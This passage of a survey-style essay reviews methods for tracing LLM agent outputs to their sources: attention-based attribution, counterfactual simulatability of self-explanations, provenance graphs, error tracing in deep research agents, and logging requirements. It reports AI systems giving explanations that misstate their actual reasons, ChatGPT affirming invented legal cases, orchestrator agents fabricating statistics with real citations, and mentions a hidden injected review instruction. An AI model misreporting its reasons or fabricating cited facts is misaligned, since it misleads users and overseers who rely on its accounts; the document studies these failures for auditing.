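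AT2 learns a coefficient θ for each head, which sets how far to trust it. The score of a source *s* is

score(*s*) = Σ θ(*l*, *h*) × A(*l*, *h*, *s*),

where A(*l*, *h*, *s*) is the attention that head *h* in layer *l* pays to *s* while the model writes the response, and the sum runs over all heads. To learn the coefficients, the researchers ran 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 examples and chose values that best predicted the effects. That takes about 64,000 runs, but only once per model. After that, attributing a new response takes less than half the time of a single run.

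On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite's approach with many ablations. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. In a repeat of the pruning experiment on HotpotQA, pruning with AT2 improved the answers more than pruning with 32 ablations per question did.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) doubt that the coefficients carry over so well, because the heads that matter may depend on the task. Their method, AttnTrace, uses no training. For each passage, it averages the attention on only the few tokens that receive the most, because the rest is mostly noise. It also repeats the measurement on random subsets of the passages, because two instructions that call for the same output will otherwise split the model's attention. On falsehoods planted in HotpotQA, AttnTrace reached a precision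 of 0.95 in about 10 seconds, while TracLLM reached 0.80 in more than 100 seconds.

When a closed model such as GPT-5 produced the output, AttnTrace gives that output to an open model such as Llama-3.1-8B and measures the open model's attention. The result shows how Llama connects the context to the output, so it applies to GPT-5 only if the two models process the context in similar ways. That assumption is fairly safe for the paper's example of a hidden instruction to write a positive review. It is less safe for a subtle misreading, which only one of the models might make.

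### Attributing answers to written thoughts

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the answer depends on that text as well as on the documents. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry call tracing an answer to sentences in this reasoning "thought attribution". It needs no new method, because the reasoning is already in the context when the model writes its answer. They tested AT2 on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B with questions about reading passages and about opinions on global issues. It again performed about as well as running many ablations for each answer.

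*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) extends this to the intermediate reasoning steps. Its method, AttriCoT, removes each sentence of the question and each step of the response in turn, and records how the probability of every later step changes. A five-sentence question with a 40-step response needs 45 such runs. A linear fit then gives a table of how much each step depended on each earlier one, so a developer can trace a wrong answer back to the step where the reasoning went wrong.

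AttriCoT was tested on four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using five sets of problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic. On a set of school mathematics problems, it scored up to 15–30% higher in removal tests than an earlier method that masks sentences, and up to 70–165% higher than prompting a model to name the important steps. AttriCoT keeps every later step fixed when it deletes an earlier one. In a real run without that step, the model might have taken another route to the same answer, and checking this would require generating the reasoning again many times.

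*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the reasoning and the answer together, using two forward runs and one backward pass. The first run uses the original context, and the second replaces all the words under study with a marker that normally ends a text. DeltaTrace then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among those words, so that their scores add up to exactly that difference. A word's score is positive if it made the response more likely and negative if it made the response less likely.

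Ordinary gradients can't accurately measure the effect of masking because they describe tiny changes, and masking is a large one. For example, when *a* goes from 0 to 3, a² grows by 9. The gradient at 3 is 6, and multiplying that by the distance of 3 gives an estimated growth of 18. DeltaTrace instead uses the average slope between the two runs, which is 3 here, and gets 9. When two quantities inside the model change at once and multiply each other, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally. This convention is sensible, but a different split would give the words different scores with the same total.

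With Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best result of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks in one of its two deletion tests. Six of the tasks hide key-value pairs among distracting text. DeltaTrace did best on the three that require several values for one key, and FlashTrace, another method from 2026, did best on the three that require answers about several keys at once. With the newer Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks.

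### Results on newer models

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, July 2026) compared ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM on more recent models. On the three datasets from the ContextCite paper, ContextCite had an LDS between 0.87 and 0.96 on Qwen3-8B, and between 0.77 and 0.90 on Qwen3-32B. It had the highest LDS throughout, but AttriBoT often found a more influential top source. On TyDi QA with Qwen3-8B, removing AttriBoT's top source lowered the log-probability by about 100, compared with 62 for ContextCite's. Trinh and colleagues point out that each metric favors the method most similar to it. The LDS uses random ablations, as ContextCite does, and the top-1 drop measures the effect of leaving out one source, which is what AttriBoT estimates.

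Trinh and colleagues also trained the models on some cybersecurity texts. Once a model had learned the material, ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM tended to give lower scores to the passages in its context, and the rankings changed considerably. They treat this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after training. On the causal view, the lower score can be correct, since a model that has already learned a fact depends less on the passage that states it. But someone might take the low score to mean that the passage is irrelevant and delete evidence a reader would need to check the answer.

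## The view that the agent's own stated reasons are informative

A passenger whose booking has disappeared can ask the airline's agent why it cancelled the booking, but cannot run ContextCite on the agent. The answer takes almost no effort to get, is in plain language and is available for any action, even when the company keeps the model's probabilities secret. The passenger can also ask follow-up questions, such as whether the agent would have cancelled a booking that was two days old. A removal method returns only scores for pieces of text, so the reader must work out why those pieces mattered.

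The strongest argument for stated reasons is that a reason is useful if it helps someone predict what the model will do next. This doesn't require every stated reason to be true. Suppose an airline's agent replies that it cancels any booking less than 24 hours old once the passenger confirms. Staff can check this against other bookings, and if it holds, they have learned something about how the agent behaves without looking inside the model.

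### Reasons written before and after an action

Many agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text becomes part of the context, so it can affect the action, although the model might have done the same thing whatever it wrote. An explanation given afterward can't affect the action, just as GopherCite's quotes, which came after its answers, couldn't affect those answers. Such an explanation may be a post-rationalization, a reason the model produces to fit what it has already done.

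### Counterfactual simulatability

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) turned the argument from prediction into a measurement called counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation of one answer lets a person infer the model's answers to related questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The explanation passes this test if the model does give that answer, even though the answer is false.

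For each explanation, a language model writes related questions, and people judge which of them the explanation settles. Call that set *C*. For each question *x* in it, let *h*(*x*) be the answer people infer and *o*(*x*) the model's actual answer. Simulation precision is the share of matches:

precision = (number of questions in *C* where *h*(*x*) = *o*(*x*)) / (number of questions in *C*).

A second metric, generality, is one minus the average similarity between the questions in *C*. A rule about all birds therefore scores higher than a rule about eagles.

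Chen and colleagues found that on yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it wrote them before the answer and 84% when it wrote them after. In one case, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries rarely eat pork, then said that pork belly is not hard to find there. People's ratings of how plausible the explanations were had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.01 to 0.02), so a convincing explanation was no more likely to be predictive.

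### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Precision alone doesn't show that the explanation helped, because a reader might have guessed just as well without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have a predictor guess twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Their score, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

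If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 30% of its errors, so the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they made prediction worse.

The score can fall when a model becomes easier to predict. For example, *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that training a model to follow its own stated rules raised the accuracy of predictions made without explanations from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less room for explanations to improve accuracy.

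### The 2026 study

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Three datasets cover medical predictions (heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer). Another three cover whether an employee will quit, whether a person earns more than $50,000, and whether a bank customer will sign up for a deposit. The last covers which people a self-driving car should hit. In the first six, the two questions in a pair describe cases that differ in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.

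Five language models, four of which were also among the 18 tested, acted as predictors. Each saw the first case, the tested model's answer to it and the second case, then predicted the tested model's answer to the second case with and without the explanation. Averaged over the predictors, explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, from 64–75% to 70–82%. NSG ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger Qwen models scored higher, but size made little difference among the commercial models, with GPT-5.2 at 35% and GPT-5 mini at 34%.

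NSG varied widely between subjects. It was 43% on diabetes but only 6% on the self-driving car dilemmas, where explanations from all the Gemma models made prediction worse. Gemma 3 12B scored −30% on those dilemmas.

Some errors were unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most common answer would have had an NSG of 78%. The NSG with the explanations was 36%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score.

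### How much the predictor matters

Explanations raised the accuracy of the three open predictors by 11 to 12 percentage points. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were more accurate to begin with and gained only about 5 points. The normalized gain was also larger for the weaker predictors, at about a third, compared with a little under a quarter for the stronger ones.

Part of the benefit came from fewer false predictions that the tested model would change its answer. When the tested model gave the same answer to both questions, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. Any text that made the first answer look firm might have produced some of this reduction.

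The predictor can also cause a low score. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. The predictors seemed mostly to solve the classification task themselves, and explanations changed few of their predictions.

People may gain less from a model's explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The study is small and GPT-4 is old, but the result suggests that explanations can make people much more confident without improving their predictions much.

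In a later paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared kinds of explanation by having GPT-5 mini use them to predict how three small open models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Reasoning that the models wrote before answering raised the share of exact predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations they gave afterward raised it by only 3 to 4. Naming the sentence that a causal attribution method ranked highest raised it by 10 to 17 points, so on this task measured influence was more informative than the models' after-the-fact explanations.

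Much of the benefit of the earlier reasoning was not specific to the model that wrote it. Llama's reasoning added 24 points when GPT-5 mini was predicting Llama, and 18 on average when GPT-5 mini was predicting the other two models. The reasoning probably helped because it contained useful information about the passage.

A chain of thought does not always predict better than an explanation written for the user. Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen models' explanations to users were more helpful for prediction than their chains of thought, which were about five times as long. They randomized whether a model explained itself before or after answering, so their main results combine both cases.

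### Explanations that misled every predictor

All five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and between 5.8% and 8.8% for the commercial models listed. The predictors might have gotten some of these cases wrong without the explanation, so the rate probably overstates the harm that explanations did.

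In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a self-driving car would continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this would expect it to continue straight again if the men and women traded places, but it swerved into the men. The pedestrians' gender seems to have decided both answers, although the explanation gave a neutral principle. One pair of answers could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

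Most of the misleading explanations don't seem to conceal social bias. In the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues suspect that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

### From yes-or-no answers to agents

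All 7,000 pairs call for a choice between two answers, and none involves an agent using tools. An agent's next action could be any of many tool calls, each with its own arguments. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with news summaries. If a model explains that a summary should include the key event, a reader can infer that its summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but cannot predict the wording.

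Behavior outside prepared datasets may also be harder to explain. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched for unexpected behavior in responses to real users' prompts and in some agent transcripts, then edited the prompts to find its causes. In models that reason before answering, they found many behaviors whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning.

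Mayne and colleagues add that their models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and that an average score does not guarantee that any single explanation is reliable.

### Do the explanations show self-knowledge?

Any sensible text about heart disease might help a predictor, regardless of its source. To test whether explanations help only by supplying such general information, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer. If explanations help only in this way, the swap should make no difference. The table gives the NSG for the top models in each family.

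| Family of the tested model | Its own explanations | Explanations from other families |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models' own explanations did better than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves, and that their explanations therefore contain information an outside observer could not get.

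The table supports a weaker conclusion. Explanations from other families kept 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what helped the predictors was not specific to the tested model. The rest could have several causes, one being that models that reason before answering could repeat parts of that reasoning, which the other models never saw. The Gemma models don't reason this way and still had an advantage, but it was the smallest, and it shrank to 0.8 percentage points when the researchers included all the models.

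The other models were also at a disadvantage because each was explaining its own answer, which it may have reached for different reasons, and couldn't study the tested model's other answers. Someone who had read a few hundred of GPT-5.2's diagnoses might describe its habits better than GPT-5.2 does. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that an observer could learn the same things from the model's inputs and outputs.

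Similarity could also explain the advantage, since a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), models' stated judgments about sentences matched their own probabilities no better than this resemblance would predict.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a stricter standard, under which a report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any judgment a third party could make with the same amount of computation or less. They had four models write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature, which controls how random the output is, was high or low. The models judged their own temperature no better than they judged that of other models, and they nearly always answered "high" after being asked for a "crazy"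 sentence.

In fairer comparisons, researchers train both a model and an outsider to predict the model's behavior, and the model sometimes predicts it better. But *Looking Inward* (2024) found no such advantage in predicting whether hints would sway the model's answers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models predict themselves better than they predict others because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this advantage doesn't show awareness of their own processing. That interpretation also fits the small advantage in the table.

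### Sarkar's objection

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's account of its own output is not an explanation. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the software runs the model again to generate the account. To explain the mechanism, the account would have to draw on the training data, parameters or internal activations that produced the output. If the model has no access to these while it writes the account, the account cannot reflect them. Asking for the output and the explanation in one prompt may change the answer, but it doesn't give the model this access.

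Sarkar calls chatbots' explanations of their own answers "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they describe, and warns that they make false answers more persuasive. Lawyers in New York who filed a brief citing invented cases had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that they could find it in legal databases. Sarkar still thinks exoplanations can help people think critically about an answer, and suggests that chatbots offer arguments for and against it while making clear that these arguments don't explain how the chatbot produced it.

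Sarkar considers citations to web pages "true explanations" because they rely on something separate from the model. That is fair when software attaches the source, but when a model writes its own citation numbers, they are open to the same objection as its stated reasons.

The main reply is that a stated reason can have predictive value without such access. The same parameters produce both a model's diagnosis and its explanation. If the model has learned to associate chest pain with heart disease, that association can shape both, so the explanation may name the right symptom even though the model has not inspected how it reached the diagnosis. The gains Mayne and colleagues measured show that stated reasons often have this predictive value.

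The premise about access is also too strong. When an explanation follows an answer in the same context, the model's attention draws on internal results from the earlier text, so some information about the first computation is still available. It is unclear whether models use this information to report on themselves. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, judge the evidence insufficient to show that models monitor their internal states, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on privileged access mixed.

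A reason that predicts well can still be wrong about the cause of a particular action. Suppose the airline agent cancels whenever a passenger says "yes", and the policy clause has no effect on it. The agent says it cancelled because the policy allows cancellation after confirmation. This reason correctly predicts that the agent will cancel for the next passenger who confirms. But if the airline then tightened the clause to stop such cancellations, the agent would keep making them.

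## The view that sources should be recorded while the agent runs

An airline's own software puts messages into its agent's context, so the airline doesn't have to ask the agent which ones were there when it cancelled a booking. The software can save a copy of each message as it adds it, along with the time and the step that received it. People who hold this view want developers to build such a record into the agent, so that an account of an action doesn't depend on the model's explanation or a later reconstruction.

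### Why record during the run

Recording sources takes less compute than measuring their influence. ContextCite needs dozens of extra model runs to attribute one answer, while a log needs none. Recording also works with closed models, since the logging program runs outside the model.

Some evidence is gone by the time anyone asks for it, because web pages change and an agent may overwrite its memories or replace its conversation with a summary. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch and colleagues, August 2026) compared research reports with the web pages behind them. It took the pages from the run logs instead of downloading them again, which avoided paywalls and pages that had changed since the run. The logs also made it possible to discard citations to web addresses that the system had never retrieved.

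A log is especially useful for ruling out sources. If a page never entered the context, the agent can't have taken anything from it during that run. In one report that Hirsch and colleagues examined, a sentence cited a study of what Japanese consumers will pay for food safety. Two parts of that sentence appeared in nothing the writing agent had received. The cited study does discuss some of those points, so a reader who opened it might have been partly satisfied, but the log shows that the agent got them from somewhere else. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model had learned about the subject in training.

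### Items, steps and relations

A plain log lists events in the order they happened. It may show that an agent read a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues therefore define execution provenance as a graph.

The graph has two main kinds of node. An evidence unit is an item whose content someone can compare with other content, such as a message, a passage, a tool result or a memory. An execution unit is something that happened, with an actor and a start and end time, such as a tool call. Logs often store a call and its result as one entry, but the graph splits them into two nodes. Labeled edges connect the nodes. Two steps don't get an edge just because one follows the other, since the second may have nothing to do with the first.

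Much of this vocabulary comes from W3C PROV, a 2013 World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing how data came to exist. PROV has entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible), joined by relations such as "used" and "was generated by". None of these relations compares the content of two items, so PROV cannot express that a passage supports a claim. Wang and colleagues keep three PROV relations unchanged, give four a stricter meaning, and add "support" and "contradict".

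The table applies all nine to the cancelled booking. The real agent never looked up the booking, so the rows that mention a lookup are invented.

| Relation | Edge in the airline run | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The step that chose to cancel received the policy clause and the conversation | Read the log |
| Generate | That step produced the argument "3RK2T9" | Read the log |
| Update | The booking's status changed from active to cancelled | Read the log, if the database keeps versions |
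| Derive | The argument copies the number in the passenger's message | Compare the texts |
| Support | The passenger's "yes" meets the condition for cancelling | Judge the texts |
| Contradict | A lookup gives the booking's age as three days, while the passenger said ten hours | Judge the texts |
| Invalidate | After the lookup, the agent may no longer rely on its own claim that the booking is new | Judge the texts, their authority and their timing |
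| Trigger | Without the "yes", the agent would not have cancelled | Run the agent again without it |
| Depend on | With another number in the message, the call would have had another argument | Run the agent again with the change |

"Trigger" refers to whether a step happened at all, and "depend on" refers to how it turned out. The log can sometimes show what triggered a step too, when the software itself starts the step in response to an event, such as retrying after an error.

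Wang and colleagues also want each edge labeled with its origin. The software may have recorded the edge during the run, a person or model may have inferred it later, or the agent may have declared it. A citation is a "support" edge that the agent declared, and it is wrong if a judge who reads both texts does not confirm it. Without the label, a reader of the graph could not tell the agent's assertion from the judge's finding.

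### The part of the graph that shows support

Evidence tracing is the view of this graph that a reader needs to check a claim. It keeps the "support", "contradict", "invalidate" and "derive" edges and drops the other five types. It also adds candidate links where the recorded steps could have carried content from an item to a claim, but nobody has yet judged whether the item supports the claim.

In the survey's worked example, an agent answers a question using a retrieved passage and a stored memory that later proves wrong. The evidence view keeps seven of the full graph's 20 edges and adds four candidate links. An auditor can see from one of these links that the discredited memory may have reached the final answer. But the view doesn't show which claim triggered the agent's tool call. Two runs that used different tools in a different order can also have the same evidence view, so an auditor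 can't use it to reconstruct what the agent did.

The two views differ most clearly when a false memory causes an action. Suppose the airline agent has a stored note that falsely says passengers who book by mistake always want an immediate cancellation, and the note causes the agent to cancel a booking without waiting for a "yes". The full graph has a "trigger" edge from the note to the cancellation but no "support" edge, because the note does not establish that this passenger confirmed anything. The evidence view shows that the cancellation has no support but omits its cause.

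A false memory can also count as support. If the note instead falsely recorded that this passenger had confirmed by phone, it would meet the policy's condition, because the test for support does not check whether an item's content is true. The error would show up in the graph only if someone added a source that contradicts the note, such as a phone log with no such call.

### PROV-AGENT and the 3D printer

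*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adapts the standard to LLM agents and presents software that records the graph. The graph has nodes for the agent, each tool execution, each model call, and the prompt and response of that call. The software also saves the model's name and settings. Once a developer adds one line of code above each tool and wraps the model, the software captures inputs and outputs automatically.

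Souza and colleagues' test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors measure each layer as the machine prints it. A physics model predicts how several possible settings would affect the next layers, another program scores the options, and an agent running GPT-4o picks one. The agent also sees its earlier decisions, so one bad choice can affect the rest of a print with thousands of layers. The live connection between sensors and simulation was unfinished, so they used a workflow that imitates it.

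They show how the graph answers five kinds of question:

- What is the full ancestry of a decision, back to the first sensor data?
- What options did the agent have at layer 2, and what was its reasoning?
- What prompt and response lay behind a surprising decision?
- How did a decision influence later steps?
- Where did bad data enter, and where did it go?

The first and third questions need only recorded facts, and the graph answers them well. For the agent's reasoning, the software returns the model's written response. This is a stated reason, and storing it in a database does not make it more reliable. The software also does not fully answer the question about influence. It follows the "used" and "generated" edges from one decision to the next, which shows that the step for layer 3 received the decision for layer 2, but the agent might have chosen the same setting without that decision.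 Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary, and they did not measure how often these searches lead an engineer to the true cause of a fault.

### Testing one agent against its own inputs

Deep research products often divide the work among several agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, in which facts and citations get corrupted as they pass from one agent to the next. They used recorded runs to find out which agent corrupts them.

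The test takes one sentence that an agent wrote, together with everything the agent received. It assumes that those inputs are correct, so that the agent answers only for its own mistakes. A language model, GPT-5 mini, acts as the judge and goes through these steps:

1. It copies out every passage in the inputs that supports the sentence. If these passages together do not fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
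2. It works out which citations belong to each passage and sets aside the passages that have none. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is uncited input reliance, meaning that the agent used material that came without a source.
3. It looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations the sentence also carries. If these do not support the whole sentence, the error is insufficient citations.

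A sentence that passes all four steps is correct. In one case of insufficient citations, a researcher agent wrote that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI, about 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited a press release. The press release gives the $1 billion figure, but the percentage came from two other documents that the agent had read and did not cite.

Some searchers also pass on word-for-word snippets. For these, the judge checks only whether the full page supports the snippet, because taking a passage out of context can change its meaning.

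### Error rates by agent

Hirsch and colleagues tested Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the top three open-source systems on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026. They gave each system 20 questions and sampled up to ten sentences from each answer, leaving out sentences that needed no citation.

| System | Agent | Model | Share with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
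| AI-Q | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summaries | Commercial search service | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, snippets | Commercial search service | 3.8% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter (drafts the chapters) | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
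| MS-Agent | Searcher, snippets | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summaries | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |

The agents that handle one page at a time make the fewest mistakes. MS-Agent's searcher uses that system's smallest model, yet it gets almost every summary sentence right because each summary covers a single page. AI-Q's searcher combines all the pages returned for a query, and 62% of its sentences contain a mistake. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages, which fits these results.

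The kind of mistake also differs by agent. Hallucinations make up 79% of the mistakes of AI-Q's researcher but 31% of its orchestrator's. In MS-Agent, they make up 92% of the researcher's mistakes and none of the orchestrator's. The orchestrators in these two systems run stronger models than the agents below them, which may fully explain the difference. TrajectoryKit runs the same small model throughout, and hallucinations are the main kind of mistake at every stage. Nobody has yet swapped the models within one system to find out whether they cause the difference.

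### Tracing errors back from the final report

An agent can make many mistakes that never reach the reader, so Hirsch and colleagues also worked backward from the finished reports. They picked out the sentences that needed a citation but had none that supported them. For each one, they tested the orchestrator first. If it had made a mistake, they blamed it and stopped. Otherwise, they followed the supporting passages to the agents that had written them and tested those agents the same way.

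Citation recall, the share of sentences supported by their citations, was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began at the orchestrator, 14.8% at the researcher and 0.4% at the searcher. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes, and the rest were hallucinations. In MS-Agent, 52.6% of the errors began at the orchestrator and the rest at the reporter. In TrajectoryKit, all of them began at the orchestrator, which often made up a precise statistic and attached it to a real source that doesn't contain it.

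The 84.7% probably overstates the orchestrator's share. Suppose a researcher agent invents a fact and the orchestrator repeats it without its citation. The test finds the missing citation first, so it attributes the error to the orchestrator and never checks whether the researcher invented the fact. AI-Q's researcher gets 70.8% of its sentences wrong, so this may happen fairly often. The 84.7% is still useful to a developer because it identifies the last place where someone could have caught the error.

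Other errors start early and reach the reader. In one run, AI-Q's searcher summarized some articles about a new US Space Force office and added that the office would share its tracking data with civilian users, which was not in any of the articles. The researcher repeated the claim and attached links to the articles. The orchestrator summarized the researcher's note accurately and kept the links. Although the researcher and orchestrator did their jobs properly, the reader got a false claim with citations to real articles.

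In another run, a researcher agent invented a procedure for resizing a computing cluster on a schedule, including commands that aren't in the documentation it cited. The orchestrator restated this more vaguely, which made the falsehood harder to recognize.

To validate the test, graduate students classified 50 sentences from AI-Q by hand. Two students labeled each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The automatic verdict matched the final human label 76% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62, compared with 0.71 between the two students. The test also picked the same supporting passages as the students for 75% of the relevant sentences, and the backward tracing follows those passages. Because about one verdict in four differed from the human label, the method is better at finding a weak agent than at deciding which agent is responsible for a particular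 sentence.

### Two simple repairs

Based on these findings, Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the raw snippets from the cited pages instead of the researcher's error-prone notes. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without citations.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
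|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about 5 percentage points and left report quality about the same. The standard errors for recall are 3 to 4 points, so chance may account for part of the gain. The snippets repair also supports recording sources. The system already stored the snippets with their sources, and the citations improved when the orchestrator read that record instead of another agent's retelling.

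### Sources lost in memory

An agent's memories can distort the information they came from, because the agent usually stores a summary of a document, a combination of several observations or a guess at a preference. If it saves only that result, no one can later check the memory against its sources.

Suppose a passenger tells the airline agent that gold members can cancel without confirming. The agent stores "Gold members: no confirmation needed" without recording that a passenger said it. A month later, the software retrieves this note while the agent is helping a different passenger, and it looks like company policy.

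In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe how information can gain authority each time it moves, from a web page into a prompt, then into memory, and later into a plan and the argument of a tool call. This can happen even if the information was harmless and nobody meant to deceive the agent. They distinguish permission to store an item from permission to let it influence a decision. A system that has lost track of where a memory came from cannot enforce the second kind of permission.

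Wang and colleagues recommend saving each memory with its source, its date, the agent that wrote it, what was done to the original and any later changes. The airline could then give a passenger's claim less weight than a policy document. If the note turned out to be false, the airline could also find every cancellation that had used it.

Current systems are far from this. All the memory systems in the survey record something about how memories are written and retrieved, but none fully handles conflicts between memories or checks them against evidence. Some security tools do both by monitoring the agent from outside, but their findings do not last beyond the session. Repair is even less developed. Chen and colleagues drew on 683 papers and found little evidence on how to fix the summaries, rules and other memories derived from a bad one.

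### Three gaps, and logs that can be altered

Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and report three gaps. The first is that few systems use a detailed record for more than one purpose, such as checking claims, blocking unsafe actions or finding faults. Tools that check citations mostly ignore tool calls and memory, while tools that guard tool calls often don't check whether the evidence supports a claim. Recording formats also differ, and Hirsch and colleagues had to write a separate converter for each of their three systems. MS-Agent's agents cite internal notes by code, and sometimes left these codes in the final report, where they mean nothing to a reader.

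The second gap is that none of the 25 benchmark entries in the survey's catalog tests the whole chain from evidence through tools and memory to the final action. Each benchmark labels at most one relation, such as whether evidence supports a claim or which step was responsible for a failure. None scores whether a system can use its record to repair the damage from a failure.

The third is that the systems reviewed do not report any protection against later changes to their logs. Whoever runs the agent could edit, delete or reorder entries. This matters a great deal to a passenger in a dispute with an airline that holds the only copy, though it hardly matters to a developer debugging their own agent.

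A tamper-evident log makes changes to the record detectable, for example by storing a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous entry with each new one. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to protect the record's structure, meaning its nodes, edges and order. An auditor could then detect a deletion without reading private messages or passwords. This would show that nobody had altered the record since it was made, but an inferred "support" edge could still be wrong.

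These gaps apply only to the works the survey covers, which Wang and colleagues found by following citations from 15 starting points. They warn that a system missing from their tables may still exist.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system", as quoted in *EU AI Act August 2026*, a guide by the software vendor AgenticRail.

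This duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act a few days earlier. The reason given in the preamble is that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late, as were the national bodies that oversee compliance. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products.

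The stand-alone category covers fields such as employment, education, migration, biometrics and access to essential services. It would normally include an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not one that cancels flights, so the passenger in the example may have no right under Article 12 to expect a log.

The quoted wording is a call to record events. A company could log all of a hiring agent's messages and tool calls and still be unable to tell a rejected applicant which part of their file led to the rejection.

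### Seen, passed on and relied on

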